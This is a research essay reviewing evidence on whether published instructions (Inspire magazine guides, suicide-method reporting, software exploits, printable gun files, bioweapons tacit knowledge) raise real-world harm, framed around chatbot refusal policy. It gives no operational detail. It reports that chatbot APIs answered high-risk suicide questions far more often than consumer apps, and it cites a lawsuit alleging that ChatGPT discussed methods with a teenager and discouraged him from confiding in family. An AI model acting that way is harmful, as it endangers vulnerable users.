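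Conway, Parker and Looney, in *Online Jihadi Instructional Content*, examined 26 issues of *Inspire* and two similar magazines, published between 2009 and 2016. They found 43 instructional guides, 34 of them in *Inspire*. Thirteen of the 43 were about bombs. Others covered encryption, guns, choosing targets and physical exercise, and one previewed new iPhone features. The bomb guides were written for beginners and played down the difficulty, and those in *Inspire* averaged almost 32 instructional pictures each. Al-Qaeda apparently expected its readers to need a lot of help, but a count of guides and pictures cannot show what readers did with them.

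Zekulin's *From Inspire to Rumiyah* compared the tactics described in jihadist magazines with 166 Islamist-inspired plots and attacks by residents of 14 Western democracies, checking whether each tactic appeared after publication and how soon. Some did, but often only after considerable time. Zekulin concluded that the instructions had not resonated with readers "in real time".

That is good evidence against the idea that followers rush to copy a magazine when it comes out. It is weaker evidence against later use, because old issues stay online. According to Conway and colleagues, most analysts agree that the Boston Marathon bombers of April 2013 based their devices on a guide from the first issue of *Inspire*, published almost three years earlier. But a long delay also gives a plotter more time to pick up the same idea elsewhere, and matching a tactic to a publication date does not establish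 where he found it.

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, could look more closely at individual plotters. In 2014 it said that people involved in at least seven of the ten attacks planned in Britain since *Inspire* launched had read the magazine, and that it had significantly improved their capability in four of the ten. Readers in the other three plots apparently gained no comparable advantage. MI5 assessed whether the magazine had helped the plotters, whereas American officials in 1997 had often inferred help from possession alone, but outsiders cannot check how MI5 judged the improvement. Al-Qaeda, which had reasons to exaggerate, also claimed successes for the magazine, including the choice of target in the 2015 attack on the French newspaper Charlie Hebdo.

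### Can a manual teach the skill?

Shortly before *Inspire* appeared, Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, argued that online guides were much less useful to terrorists than most people assumed. He distinguished between two kinds of knowledge, using the Greek terms techne and mētis. Techne is abstract technical knowledge that can be written down in small, explicit steps. Mētis is close to tacit knowledge and includes a feel for the situation. In his view, the internet spreads techne and ideology well but mētis poorly, which was one likely reason al-Qaeda had not made better use of the internet for training.

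Kenney based this partly on five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, described in the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010). He interviewed dozens of police officers and intelligence analysts and read court documents from both countries. He accepted that militants learn from manuals but argued that the detailed steps in them are only part of what an attack requires.

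Anne Stenersen, a Norwegian researcher, studied an al-Qaeda online course in bomb-making. According to Conway and colleagues' summary of her criticism, many online recipes contained a lot of incorrect information. Stenersen compared the internet to a "pre-school of jihad" rather than a university.

People often cite Kenney and Stenersen together, but their arguments have different implications for AI. The errors Stenersen points to matter less if a reader can tell good instructions from bad, and a chatbot might help with that. Kenney's objection would hold even if every manual were accurate.

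American plots after 11 September 2001 fit his argument. In *Jihad on Main Street*, Lohmann examined 26 jihadist plots and attacks in the United States and considered seven serious. In the serious plots that involved explosives, he found that contact with experienced groups such as al-Qaeda and access to training camps best explained why some people could build an effective bomb. The others could have read the same manuals, so the manuals alone were apparently not enough.

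David Copeland, a neo-Nazi, planted three bombs in London in April 1999, killing three people and injuring 129. *What Are the Roles of the Internet in Terrorism?* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2015) describes his preparations. He downloaded a manual in 1997, found it incomplete and too complex, and gave up. More than a year later he tried a second manual and failed again, then settled for something smaller that he could manage. Lack of skill delayed him and limited what he could build, but it did not stop him. If he had given up for good in 1997, no researcher would have counted him as someone stopped by a lack of skill, because people who fail in private seldom appear in a database.

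Anders Breivik, whose attacks in Norway in 2011 killed 77 people, also got stuck when the instructions he had downloaded did not work. He wrote that he began to panic and lose heart, but after three days he found a YouTube video that solved the problem. Gill and colleagues contrast this with Copeland's long struggle and conclude that new technology had changed what people could learn online. A video can show things that are hard to put into words. It also helped that Breivik could search for his specific problem, much as a user can ask a chatbot about one.

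These attacks and the Boston bombing show that the tendency Kenney described has important exceptions. It is unclear how common those exceptions are, because nobody knows how many people tried a manual and gave up.

### Which offenders learned online

Case histories are easy to choose selectively, so two groups of researchers studied as many British offenders as they could. *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2017) used press reports and court documents to examine 223 people who had committed terrorist offences since 1990. At least 54% had used the internet to learn about some aspect of their plans, rising to 76% from 2012 onwards. About a third had used online resources to prepare for an attack, but only one in ten had used the internet to overcome a particular obstacle in planning. This last group included the men behind the 2007 car bombs in London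 and Glasgow, whose two London bombs did not explode.

Learning online was associated with more complicated attacks. The odds of having learned online were 3.34 times as high for plotters who chose a homemade bomb as for other plotters. (If half of the other plotters had learned online, about 77% of the bomb plotters would have.) People who committed arson or attacked unarmed were less likely than others to have learned online. Among those who plotted against government targets, which are usually better guarded, 83% had learned online. Lone attackers were also more likely to have learned online than members of a cell, perhaps because cell members can share skills. The paper's abstract gives the opposite result for cells, but the team's 2015 report matches the main text.

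One would expect this pattern if offenders look things up when they need to, but gaps in the sources could also explain some of it. Gill and colleagues recorded a behaviour as absent whenever they found no evidence of it, and they could find a definite "no" less than 5% of the time. A journalist covering a bomb trial has good reason to mention a downloaded manual, while one covering an arson trial may never ask what the defendant read.

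The researchers also found that offenders who had carried out lethal attacks were more likely to have learned online. This doesn't show that the learning helped them, because half of the sample had only supported terrorism in other ways, such as with money or propaganda. The comparison is therefore largely between killers and people who never tried to kill. Earlier research on lone attackers, which the team described in 2015, came closer to comparing plotters with each other, but it found that those who had used online tools to prepare were significantly less likely to kill or injure anyone. They may have been less capable to begin with, attempted something harder, or left more traces for the police to find.

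Prison assessments are a better source than newspapers. For *Identifying distinct types of internet use that predict the likelihood of planning* (2025), Schumann, Kenyon and Binder studied confidential reports that psychologists and probation officers had written on 377 people in England and Wales. All had committed offences connected to extremism and had used the internet in doing so. The researchers grouped them by what they had done online and compared how many in each group had planned or committed an attack.

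| Use of the internet | People | Planned or committed an attack | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned about methods or targets, with no sign of posting or talking to other extremists | 33 | 86% | 28 |
| Read only about ideology or extremist groups | 67 | 30% | 20 |
| Spread propaganda or talked to other extremists | 275 | 21% | 58 |

Looking up methods or targets was by far the strongest warning sign. Assessors also rated people who had done this as more capable than those who had spread propaganda or talked to other extremists, although the difference from those who had only read ideology could have been due to chance. The three groups did not differ significantly in their commitment to the cause or their readiness to use violence. If the assessors were right, tactical information was more closely associated with the ability to attack than with the desire to.

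The 86% figure describes only 33 people. Another 48 offenders had also learned about tactics online, but the researchers grouped them with those who spread propaganda or talked to others. Spreading terrorist propaganda has been a crime in Britain since 2006, so many people in the largest group were probably in court only for their posts, which lowers that group's share of attack planners. A search history full of targets also helps persuade a court that someone was planning an attack. The law would therefore have produced some of the difference between the groups even if tactical information had helped nobody.

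The last column of the table shows that about twice as many attack planners came from the largest group as from the 33 tactical learners. Police who watched only for people quietly reading manuals would have missed most of the planners in the sample.

### Propaganda and intent

Everything so far concerns people who already wanted to do harm, but propaganda might also give someone that wish. In May 2010 Roshonara Choudhry, a student with no known extremist contacts offline, stabbed the British member of parliament Stephen Timms, who survived. She had downloaded more than 100 hours of sermons by Anwar al-Awlaki, an al-Qaeda preacher, and told police that one video had convinced her that women too had a duty to fight. She used an ordinary website about Parliament to find out how Timms had voted on the Iraq war. She needed no manual, so a restriction on attack methods would not have hindered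 her.

Her case is unusual. Gill and colleagues found signs that 14% of the 223 offenders they studied, or about 31 people, had decided on violence after seeing something online. They could not establish how soon after viewing the material each person decided, or how much similar material the person had already seen. Offenders' own accounts are also limited evidence, because someone under arrest may overstate a video's influence, and someone who listens to 100 hours of sermons was probably receptive before hearing them all.

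For most offenders, the internet seems to have strengthened beliefs they already held. A smaller study of 15 radicalised people, described in the 2015 report by Gill and colleagues, drew on interviews, trial records and logs of computer activity. All 15 had relied on the internet for information and propaganda, and it gave them more chances to confirm their views than offline life did. But it had not necessarily made them radicalise faster, and contact with other people remained crucial. In the larger British sample, those who had learned online had more than four times the odds of having dealt face to face with a network of fellow believers, compared with those who had not.

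Earlier research on prison assessments in England and Wales, which Schumann and colleagues cite, found that offenders radicalised mostly or entirely online had weaker ties to an extremist group or cause than those with face-to-face influences. They also had lower ratings for both intent and capability. This suggests that propaganda alone is not a powerful cause of harmful acts, though it could still do harm by drawing in people who would otherwise have had no involvement.

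Researchers cannot ethically run a randomised experiment that tries to turn volunteers into terrorists. They can show people relatively mild material and ask about their attitudes, but a small change in questionnaire answers is very different from a decision to attack someone.

### Comparisons between countries

The political scientist David Benson argued in *Why the Internet is Not Increasing Terrorism* (2014) that internet access had grown worldwide without a corresponding increase in completed attacks across national borders. He thought governments gained at least as much from the internet as terrorists did, since online activity can be traced.

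Benson thought so many analysts disagreed with him because they reasoned backwards, starting with an attack and then looking for ways the attackers had used the internet (Bailey, 2014, *The Internet Does Not Increase Terrorism*). Almost everyone uses the internet, so they always found some. Earlier terrorists used the post and the telephone, but few people concluded that the post had caused terrorism. This is a fair criticism of many case studies, including some in the 1997 report.

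Benson's own evidence has a similar weakness. Police and intelligence agencies put far more effort into preventing cross-border attacks after 2001, and al-Qaeda lost its bases in Sudan and Afghanistan, so attacks might have fallen faster without the internet. Benson also left out most terrorism by focusing on cross-border attacks. Bailey, who agrees with him, notes that deaths from terrorism worldwide rose by 61% in 2013, mostly in countries where relatively few people were online.

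A later analysis of domestic terrorism in up to 151 countries from 2000 to 2019 reached the opposite conclusion. It found that such terrorism became more likely as a larger share of the population used social media. The researchers thought social media helped extremists recruit, mobilise and train people, and also made politics more polarised. Both findings could be correct, because a local group can recruit neighbours through social media and then meet them, while a group sending attackers abroad has more to fear from surveillance.

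*Communications Technology and Terrorism* offers another way to reconcile them. It covers 199 countries from 1970 to 2014 and includes newspapers, radio and television as well as the internet. Terrorism was most common at intermediate levels of communications technology. The proposed explanation is that better communications first help terrorists to spread their message and organise, but eventually help the authorities more. If so, researchers could find that terrorism rises, falls or stays the same as communications improve, depending on which countries and years they study.

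The most detailed figures come from *Online Interest in Radical Islam and Terrorist Attacks* (Nicolini, Sabatini and Fantazzini, 2025). It compares monthly Google searches for 47 terms connected with radical Islam, in 149 countries between 2004 and 2015, with 21,710 attacks by Islamist groups. A one-standard-deviation rise in searches was associated with an increase in attacks equal to about 12% of the average. Violent search terms were clearly associated with attacks, but the names of al-Qaeda and Islamic State were not. In a check against non-Islamist attacks, the same searches showed no relationship.

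Much of the evidence fits the explanation that people search because an attack has just happened, and Nicolini and colleagues do not claim that searches cause terrorism. People searched more when attacks wounded more people. Searches in one month were weakly associated with attacks in the next, but the association disappeared when the researchers analyzed popular and extreme terms separately. Few of the 47 terms concerned methods, so the study provides little evidence about instructions.

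### Reading first or planning first

The same problem affects the studies of individual offenders. Someone may read a manual and then decide to build a bomb, or may look for a manual because they have already decided to build one. Something else, such as a war or contact with a recruiter, may lead them to do both. In all three cases, the plotter would have a manual on their computer. Gill and colleagues called this a chicken-and-egg problem and admitted that their data could not solve it, because press reports rarely give the order of events. They thought it more plausible that plotters searched because their plans required it, since people attempting harder attacks had searched more.

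If they are right, instructions seldom create intent, but instructions can still do harm. Copeland wanted to attack people before he found a manual he could use, and the manual helped him do it. Without it, he might have found another manual or chosen a weapon that required no instructions.

Gill and colleagues suggested examining the hard drives of convicted terrorists, where dated files and searches could show whether the reading or the planning came first. That would do much to settle the dispute over intent. To learn how much the instructions helped, researchers would also need to find people who wanted to attack but could not get usable instructions, and who have little reason to come forward.

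## Suicide methods, software flaws and printable guns

Many of the would-be bombers in the case files had instructions they could not follow. Lack of skill is a smaller obstacle to suicide, attacks on software and making guns with a printer. Suicide usually takes little skill, so information may be all that a person at risk lacks. People can use a program that exploits a software flaw even if they could never have written it, and a printer with a design file can replace some of a gunsmith's work. Deaths, attacks on computers and seized guns are also easier to count than terrorist plots, so researchers can compare what people published with what others did afterwards.

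### A best-selling suicide guide

In 1991 a suicide guide written for people with terminal illnesses became a best-seller in the United States. According to EBSCO's *Suicide and Censorship*, the publisher sold 550,000 hardback copies. Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (1993) compared suicides in New York City before and after the guide appeared. Deaths by a method it recommended rose substantially, while deaths by other methods and the overall suicide rate did not change significantly. Few of the people who had apparently used the guide were terminally ill.

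Marzuk, Tardiff and Leon (1994) found much the same in a national follow-up. Between 1990 and 1991, deaths by one recommended method rose by 30.8%, from 334 to 437, and deaths by the other rose by 5.4%, from 3,143 to 3,314. Deaths by other methods and the total number of suicides did not change. They thought the figures supported the idea that the guide influenced people's choice of method, but did not prove it.

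EBSCO concludes that the guide affected how people died but not how many did. The first claim is well supported, but the national figures cannot establish the second. About 31,000 Americans a year died by suicide at the time, and the two recommended methods together accounted for 274 more deaths in 1991 than in 1990. Even if all 274 were additional deaths, the total would have risen by less than 1%, and it often changes that much from year to year by chance. The New York study covered far fewer deaths, so it was even less likely to detect a change in the total.

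### Reports of celebrity deaths

News coverage provides more data because it recurs. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined 20 studies that compared suicides before and after media reports. In the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide, typically about a month, total suicides rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%). When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%). Each additional article of ordinary suicide coverage was associated with a 0.2% increase in suicides, which could easily have been chance.

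The increase in total suicides matters most, because the total would not change if people only switched methods. Information about the method probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Suppose that a celebrity's method normally accounts for a quarter of suicides. A 30% rise in deaths by that method would then add 7.5% to the total, and the rest of a 13% rise would have to come from other methods. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues suggest that some people identify with the person who died, or come to see suicide as a more acceptable response to their difficulties. In their data, suicides rose by 17% in studies of entertainers and by 8% in studies of other celebrities. A report of a politician's death can contain as much detail about the method as a report of an actor's, so the gap suggests that sympathy or admiration plays a part.

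The true effect may be smaller than 13%. The researchers found signs that studies showing no effect had gone unpublished, and three of the 14 studies of total suicides were about Robin Williams's death. When they kept only the best of those three, the estimate fell to 10%. No study followed events for more than two months, so some of the people who died might have died later anyway. Even so, a rise of this size that recurs after the deaths of different celebrities in different countries is hard to explain as coincidence.

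### A new method in East Asia

The meta-analysis left out 19 studies of newly emerging methods. People already know about common methods, so a news report adds little to what they could do. A report of an unfamiliar method gives readers new information, and events in East Asia after 1998 show that this can make a large difference.

In November 1998, Hong Kong's media heavily covered one woman's suicide by a method that had been very rare. Within five years the method was the second most common in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2014) tracked its spread through five places and checked whether the overall suicide rate rose as it spread.

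| | Year the rise began | Share of suicides in the mid-1990s | Share in 2011 | Overall suicide rate as the method spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 1999 | 0.4% | 13.4% | Rose |
| Singapore | 2000 (uncertain) | 0.8% | 4.9% | No associated rise |
| Taiwan | 2001 | 0.6% | 24.1% | Rose |
| Japan | 2003 | 4.9% | 9.7% | Rose among women but not men |
| South Korea | 2008 | 0.7% | 7.0% | No associated rise |

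Their yearly counts allow a rough test of whether people were only switching methods. In Hong Kong, total suicides rose by about 315 between 1998 and 2003, from about 955 to about 1,270, and deaths by the new method rose by 304. Deaths by other methods therefore stayed about level, but they would have fallen by about 300 if people had only been switching. Among Japanese men, deaths by the new method rose by about 2,600 between 2002 and 2005, but the total rose by only about 700, so most of the men who used the new method would probably have used another one otherwise.

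Hong Kong was also in economic trouble in those years, which may have raised the total. Chang and colleagues point out that a recession would be unlikely to increase deaths by one method alone. But it could have made more people suicidal, some of whom then used the new method instead of an older one. *Suicide Methods in Asia* reports that the people who used the new method differed from those who used other methods, and that some of them might not otherwise have died by suicide. This is a reason to think the method itself increased the total.

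To see whether news coverage drove the spread, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2013) compared daily suicides in Taiwan from 1998 to 2002 with reports in two major newspapers. Each report about the new method was associated with 16% more deaths by that method the next day (7% to 26%). Reports about other methods were associated with no change. *Media effects on suicide methods* (Cheng, Chen and Yip, 2017) summarises earlier research that shows the same pattern. In that research, reports of a familiar method apparently mattered only when a celebrity had used it.

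Deaths also lead to news coverage. In Taiwan, each death by the new method was followed by 31% more reports about it the next day, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Two findings suggest that newspaper coverage contributed to the deaths. Coverage peaked in February 2002, four months before the deaths did, and in a separate study, 87% of people who had survived an attempt by this method said the media had contributed to their choice.

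Deaths stayed high after the newspapers lost interest. Chen and colleagues concluded that use of a method can sustain itself once enough people know of it. *Suicide epidemics* (Thomas, Chang and Gunnell, 2011) describes a similar, earlier case in northern Sri Lanka. Local media reported the deaths of two schoolgirls by a method that the area's hospital had not seen in 1980. The hospital treated 23 cases in 1981, 46 in 1982 and 103 in 1983. Withholding details probably saves the most lives in the first months, when few people know of a method, and far fewer once it is common knowledge.

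Many countries now have guidelines that ask journalists to leave out such details. These are probably the closest precedent for a chatbot's refusal to discuss methods. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) found that news items were 33% more likely to omit the method after guidelines came out. Only three of its 15 studies measured suicides, too few for a firm conclusion about whether the guidelines save lives.

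### Britain's household gas

The best-known evidence that obstacles can prevent suicide comes from means restriction. Household gas in Britain used to be poisonous, and in 1963 it accounted for 40% of suicides in England and Wales. The industry gradually switched to a non-toxic supply for reasons unrelated to suicide. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that annual suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides kept rising in most other European countries.

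Gas accounted for about 40 per cent of the 5,714 suicides, or about 2,290 deaths, and the total fell by 2,021. If everyone who would have used gas had turned to another method, the total would hardly have changed, so the size of the fall is evidence against full displacement. Clarke and Mayhew took this as strong support for situational crime prevention, even where people have strong motives.

Other researchers found more switching. Kreitman's *The coal gas story* (1976) confirmed that gas suicides had fallen in every age and sex group, but found that suicides by other methods had generally increased, sharply in some groups. *Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, 2000) traced the increase to a single method and found that this increase partly offset the benefit among women and younger men. Scotland and the Netherlands also changed their gas, but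 saw smaller effects. Clarke and Mayhew (*Crime as Opportunity*, 1989) thought that a separate rise in suicide had hidden the benefit in those countries, but accepted that switching could also explain the figures.

A later British change, a 1993 regulation that incidentally made another common method less lethal, had mixed results. Amos, Appleby and Kiernan (2001) found that suicides by that method fell in all age groups. The overall suicide rate also fell, but not among young people, who increasingly used a different method. Means restriction can save many lives, but how many depends on which alternatives people know of and find acceptable.

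People in Britain still knew that gas had been dangerous, but that knowledge was no longer useful once the supply had changed in nearly every home. A refusal by one chatbot, like England's steering-lock rule, leaves the alternatives in place. The gas change is still relevant to refusals because it is strong evidence that people in a crisis do not always search for a substitute, even when several are within reach.

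### Chatbots and people at risk

A chatbot can give someone in crisis information about methods, but it can also urge them to call a helpline, which a printed guide for the terminally ill was unlikely to do. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With the 800 million weekly users it then reported, that was about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate does not show whether the conversations helped or harmed them.

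In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 30 suicide-related questions to five widely used models. They asked each model every question 100 times through its consumer app and 100 times through its application programming interface (API), which other companies use to build the model into their own products. Thirteen mental health clinicians had earlier rated how risky it would be to answer each question.

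| Clinicians' rating of the question | Direct answers in consumer apps | Direct answers through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Very high risk | 4.6% | 24.8% |
| High risk | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| All 30 questions | 62.2% | 77.4% |

The consumer apps evidently had safeguards that the models lacked when accessed through the API. A game or study aid built on the same model might lack them too unless the developer added them. The researchers gave the models no safety instructions, which a developer might add, so the API figures are close to a worst case.

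A direct answer is not necessarily harmful. Some of the questions were requests for advice on coping with suicidal thoughts, and refusing those would have been worse than answering. Others were requests for national statistics that any public health website provides. Cantor and colleagues did not study what users did after getting an answer.

*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026), a review of 11 studies, includes one in which 48% of the commercial chatbot apps tested never directed a suicidal user to emergency services. This failure may matter more than an occasional answer about methods, because someone who already knows a method gains little from a refusal alone but might still call an emergency number if given one.

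Families have made much more serious claims in court. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. That November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Transcripts can show what the chatbot wrote, but it is much harder to establish what he would have done without it. Much of what the parents allege also concerns encouragement and isolation rather than methods.

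### Software flaws and the code that exploits them

A software flaw is a programming mistake that lets an outsider do something the system's owner did not intend. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is the software maker's repair. Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish the flaws they find. Publishing a flaw warns users and pressures the maker to fix it, but it also shows attackers where the flaw is.

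Arora, Nandkumar and Telang tried to measure the effect in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), using honeypots, decoy computers that record attacks on themselves. Attacks increased slowly while a flaw was secret and fell quickly after somebody published it. They spiked when a software maker released a patch for a flaw that had not been public. Skilled attackers can find such a flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks.

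In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras searched records from 11 million computers running antivirus software for attacks on flaws that were not yet public. They identified 18 such flaws, which attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Once the flaws were public, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

That figure is the extreme case. The 18 flaws were unusual because someone already had a working exploit for each one before it was disclosed. Attackers had generally saved these exploits for a few chosen targets. After disclosure they had less reason to hold back, and other criminals could start exploiting the flaws too. The honeypot study covered a wider range of flaws, many of which attackers may never have thought worth exploiting. Its results are a better guide to the average disclosure, while Bilge and Dumitras's results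 show how harmful a disclosure can be.

Most published flaws lead to no known attack. In *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (2020), Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues examined about 76,000 flaws published between 2009 and 2018 and found evidence that attackers had exploited about 4,200 of them (5% to 6%). Exploit code was public for about 9,700. About half of the exploited flaws were in that group, so attackers exploited roughly one in five flaws with public exploit code and one in 30 without it.

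Public code may not have caused all of the sevenfold difference. People tend to write exploits for easily attacked flaws in popular software, and criminals prefer the same flaws. Attackers also often write or buy code instead of using public code, as they did for the other half of the exploited flaws.

Some attackers don't wait for disclosure. The security company VulnCheck counted 768 software flaws whose exploitation was first publicly reported in 2024. Attackers had begun exploiting nearly a quarter of them on or before the day the flaw became public. Publication cannot have alerted those first attackers, although it may have helped later ones.

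Defenders reply that secrecy leaves users exposed for longer, and there is good evidence for this. In a 2010 study, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that disclosing a flaw made the software's maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The threat of publication can also speed up repairs. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days before it publishes the details. By its count, makers took an average of 52 days to repair the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Most users therefore had a repair available before attackers had the details.

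A patch protects only the people who install it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency had been using to break into computers. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's exploit. In May, two months after the patch came out, a program called WannaCry used the exploit to spread by itself, infecting more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupting hospitals across England.

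WannaCry shows the difference between describing a software flaw and releasing a tool that exploits it. Someone who reads about a flaw still has to write code that works reliably on other people's machines, which many readers can't do, but a published exploit lets them skip that work. It can also save time for skilled attackers who might eventually have built their own, such as the experienced North Korean hackers whom the American and British governments blamed for WannaCry.

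The same feature makes exploit code useful to defenders. A company can run it against its own network to find machines that still need the patch, and security teams use it to check that a repair works. A ban on publishing exploits would deprive them of this test without hindering attackers who write their own code. This is a stronger argument for publishing after users have had time to install the patch than for publishing on the first day.

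### Printable guns

Gun files fall between a manual and a working tool. In May 2013 the American group Defense Distributed published files for a plastic pistol that fires one shot at a time. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days before the US State Department told the group to take them down, and copies stayed online. No wave of shootings with the pistol followed. Most people who downloaded the files were presumably curious or making a political point, and anyone who wanted a gun for a crime in the United States could get a better one.

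Designs have improved since then, and police find printed guns more often. The campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety collected figures from about 20 American police departments, which recovered just over 30 printed guns in 2020 and about 325 in 2024, though officers may also have become better at recognising them. Printed guns are still a small share of homemade guns. American police forces recovered more than 27,000 suspected homemade guns in 2023, and most such guns have come from kits of nearly finished parts, which are even easier to use than a printer.

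Someone who prints a gun doesn't need the skill to shape its frame, the part that US law treats as the firearm, and also avoids a background check. The maker still has to print parts that can withstand firing, get the metal components that most workable designs need, assemble everything correctly and find ammunition. When Pennsylvania police arrested a suspect in the December 2024 killing of Brian Thompson, an insurance executive, they reported finding a pistol with a printed frame, a metal slide and barrel, and ordinary factory ammunition.

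These remaining steps are easier in the United States, where people can legally buy gun parts and ammunition in most places. Files could matter more in countries with strict gun laws, where an attacker has fewer alternatives. In 2020 designers released a semi-automatic weapon intended for people in such countries. In 2022 the terrorism researcher Rajan Basra counted at least nine cases in Europe and Australia since 2019 in which extremists, terrorists or paramilitaries had made printed guns or tried to. That is a small number, but few of these people could have bought a gun from a shop instead.

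Stephan Balliet, who attacked a synagogue in the German city of Halle in October 2019, had built several guns at home, some with printed parts, and wanted to show that improvised weapons worked. He failed to get through the door of the synagogue, where about 50 people were worshipping, then killed two people nearby. His guns jammed repeatedly, which probably saved lives. He had files and manuals, but he still needed a workshop and had no reliable way to test the result. As with the bomber David Copeland, lack of skill limited what he could do but did not prevent the attack.

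Someone has to repeat the work for every printed gun, but an exploit can run on thousands of machines once one person has built it. If a gun file becomes 10% easier to use, a few more people may each make one gun, which might fail. A comparable improvement in exploit code reaches every attacker who copies it, and the exploit keeps doing damage until users install the patch.

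## Hands-on skill in biological weapons programmes

People can run a published software exploit without having the skill to write it. Many people who have studied past weapons programmes think biology offers few such shortcuts. They think governments and terrorists had plenty of written knowledge but failed, or took years longer than they expected, because they lacked hands-on skill. If that is still true, a chatbot that explains biology well adds little danger. Some biologists, however, think the skill is much easier to acquire than this history suggests.

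### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s and became a cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to hasten the end of the world. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) reconstructed its weapons work in *Aum Shinrikyo* with help from key members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the project in its early stages, summarises its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Apparently nobody had questioned these members in detail about biological weapons before, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical weapons that had killed people.

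The cult had most of what a terrorist group could want. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, owned about two dozen properties and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine before doing doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. The police did not interfere with the programme. In 1990 the cult sprayed material around Tokyo and near two American naval bases, and the authorities did not notice. In 1993 neighbours of a cult building complained about a foul smell, and police collected samples but did not test them until after the cult's best-known attack two years later.

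None of the biological attacks seems to have hurt anyone. Members who accidentally inhaled the material reported no ill effects, and one who reportedly fell into a production tank and nearly drowned did not get sick.

The cult did better with chemistry. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. The attack eventually killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports how Danzig explained the difference when he presented the first edition of his study. He said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult's head of biology was a virologist who lacked that feel for bacteria.

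Lack of skill is only one explanation for the failure. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a harmful form of either of the two organisms it worked with seriously. Some analysts attribute this to a clerical error or sabotage, and others think the cult intended only a trial run. Danzig and colleagues speculate that members knew one of their organisms was harmless and hoped to alter it, though Bleek thinks altering it was almost certainly beyond their abilities.

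The cult was also badly run and afraid of being caught. Its priorities changed with Asahara's whims, and members spent time on plasma guns and earthquake machines. They avoided legitimate suppliers of organisms, presumably because the police could have traced an order. When police arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

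A chatbot might have made up for some of the cult's missing experience, but it could not have supplied an organism or made Asahara patient. Bleek concludes that the programme had so many problems that fixing any one of them would probably not have been enough. The cult also made poor use of the information it had. It sprayed its first product even though the mice it was tested on had shown no ill effects.

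Asahara concluded from the failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

### State programmes

Governments had more money and time than Aum but also struggled. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) examined past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and found that gathering the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee success. For her later book of the same name, she interviewed former weapons scientists from both countries and studied archives. She argues that living organisms behave unpredictably and are sensitive to handling, so a bioweapons programme depends more than most on specialised knowledge.

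Organisations can lose that knowledge. According to *Book review*, she argues that programmes tended to fail because they neither kept their scientists' tacit knowledge nor shared it effectively, so staff could not build on solutions their colleagues had already found. The Soviet programme, which she covers in a chapter called "Failed Integration", employed tens of thousands of people but divided them among separate institutes under heavy secrecy, so a scientist who had solved a problem often could not discuss it with the people who needed the answer.

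A Soviet production plant in Kazakhstan is the best-studied example. It received written procedures and experienced staff from older sites, but still took several years to make a weapon that the Soviet military already had. Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science and security, used the plant in *Bioweapons proliferation* to show how hard it is to apply the idea of tacit knowledge to policy. A related case study, *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, concluded that money, recipes, equipment and buildings were not enough to produce a militarily useful weapon. Production also required the accumulated experience of people who had done the work. For this reason, Western governments in the 1990s worried about where unemployed Soviet scientists, as well as their documents, would end up.

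Documents fail to transfer such experience for ordinary reasons. Experienced scientists leave out steps they no longer notice taking. Instructions written for one site's equipment may not suit another's, and a newcomer cannot tell which details matter. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay on the Virginia biologist Stephen Turner's blog, notes that descriptions of methods in published research also omit many small decisions and repairs.

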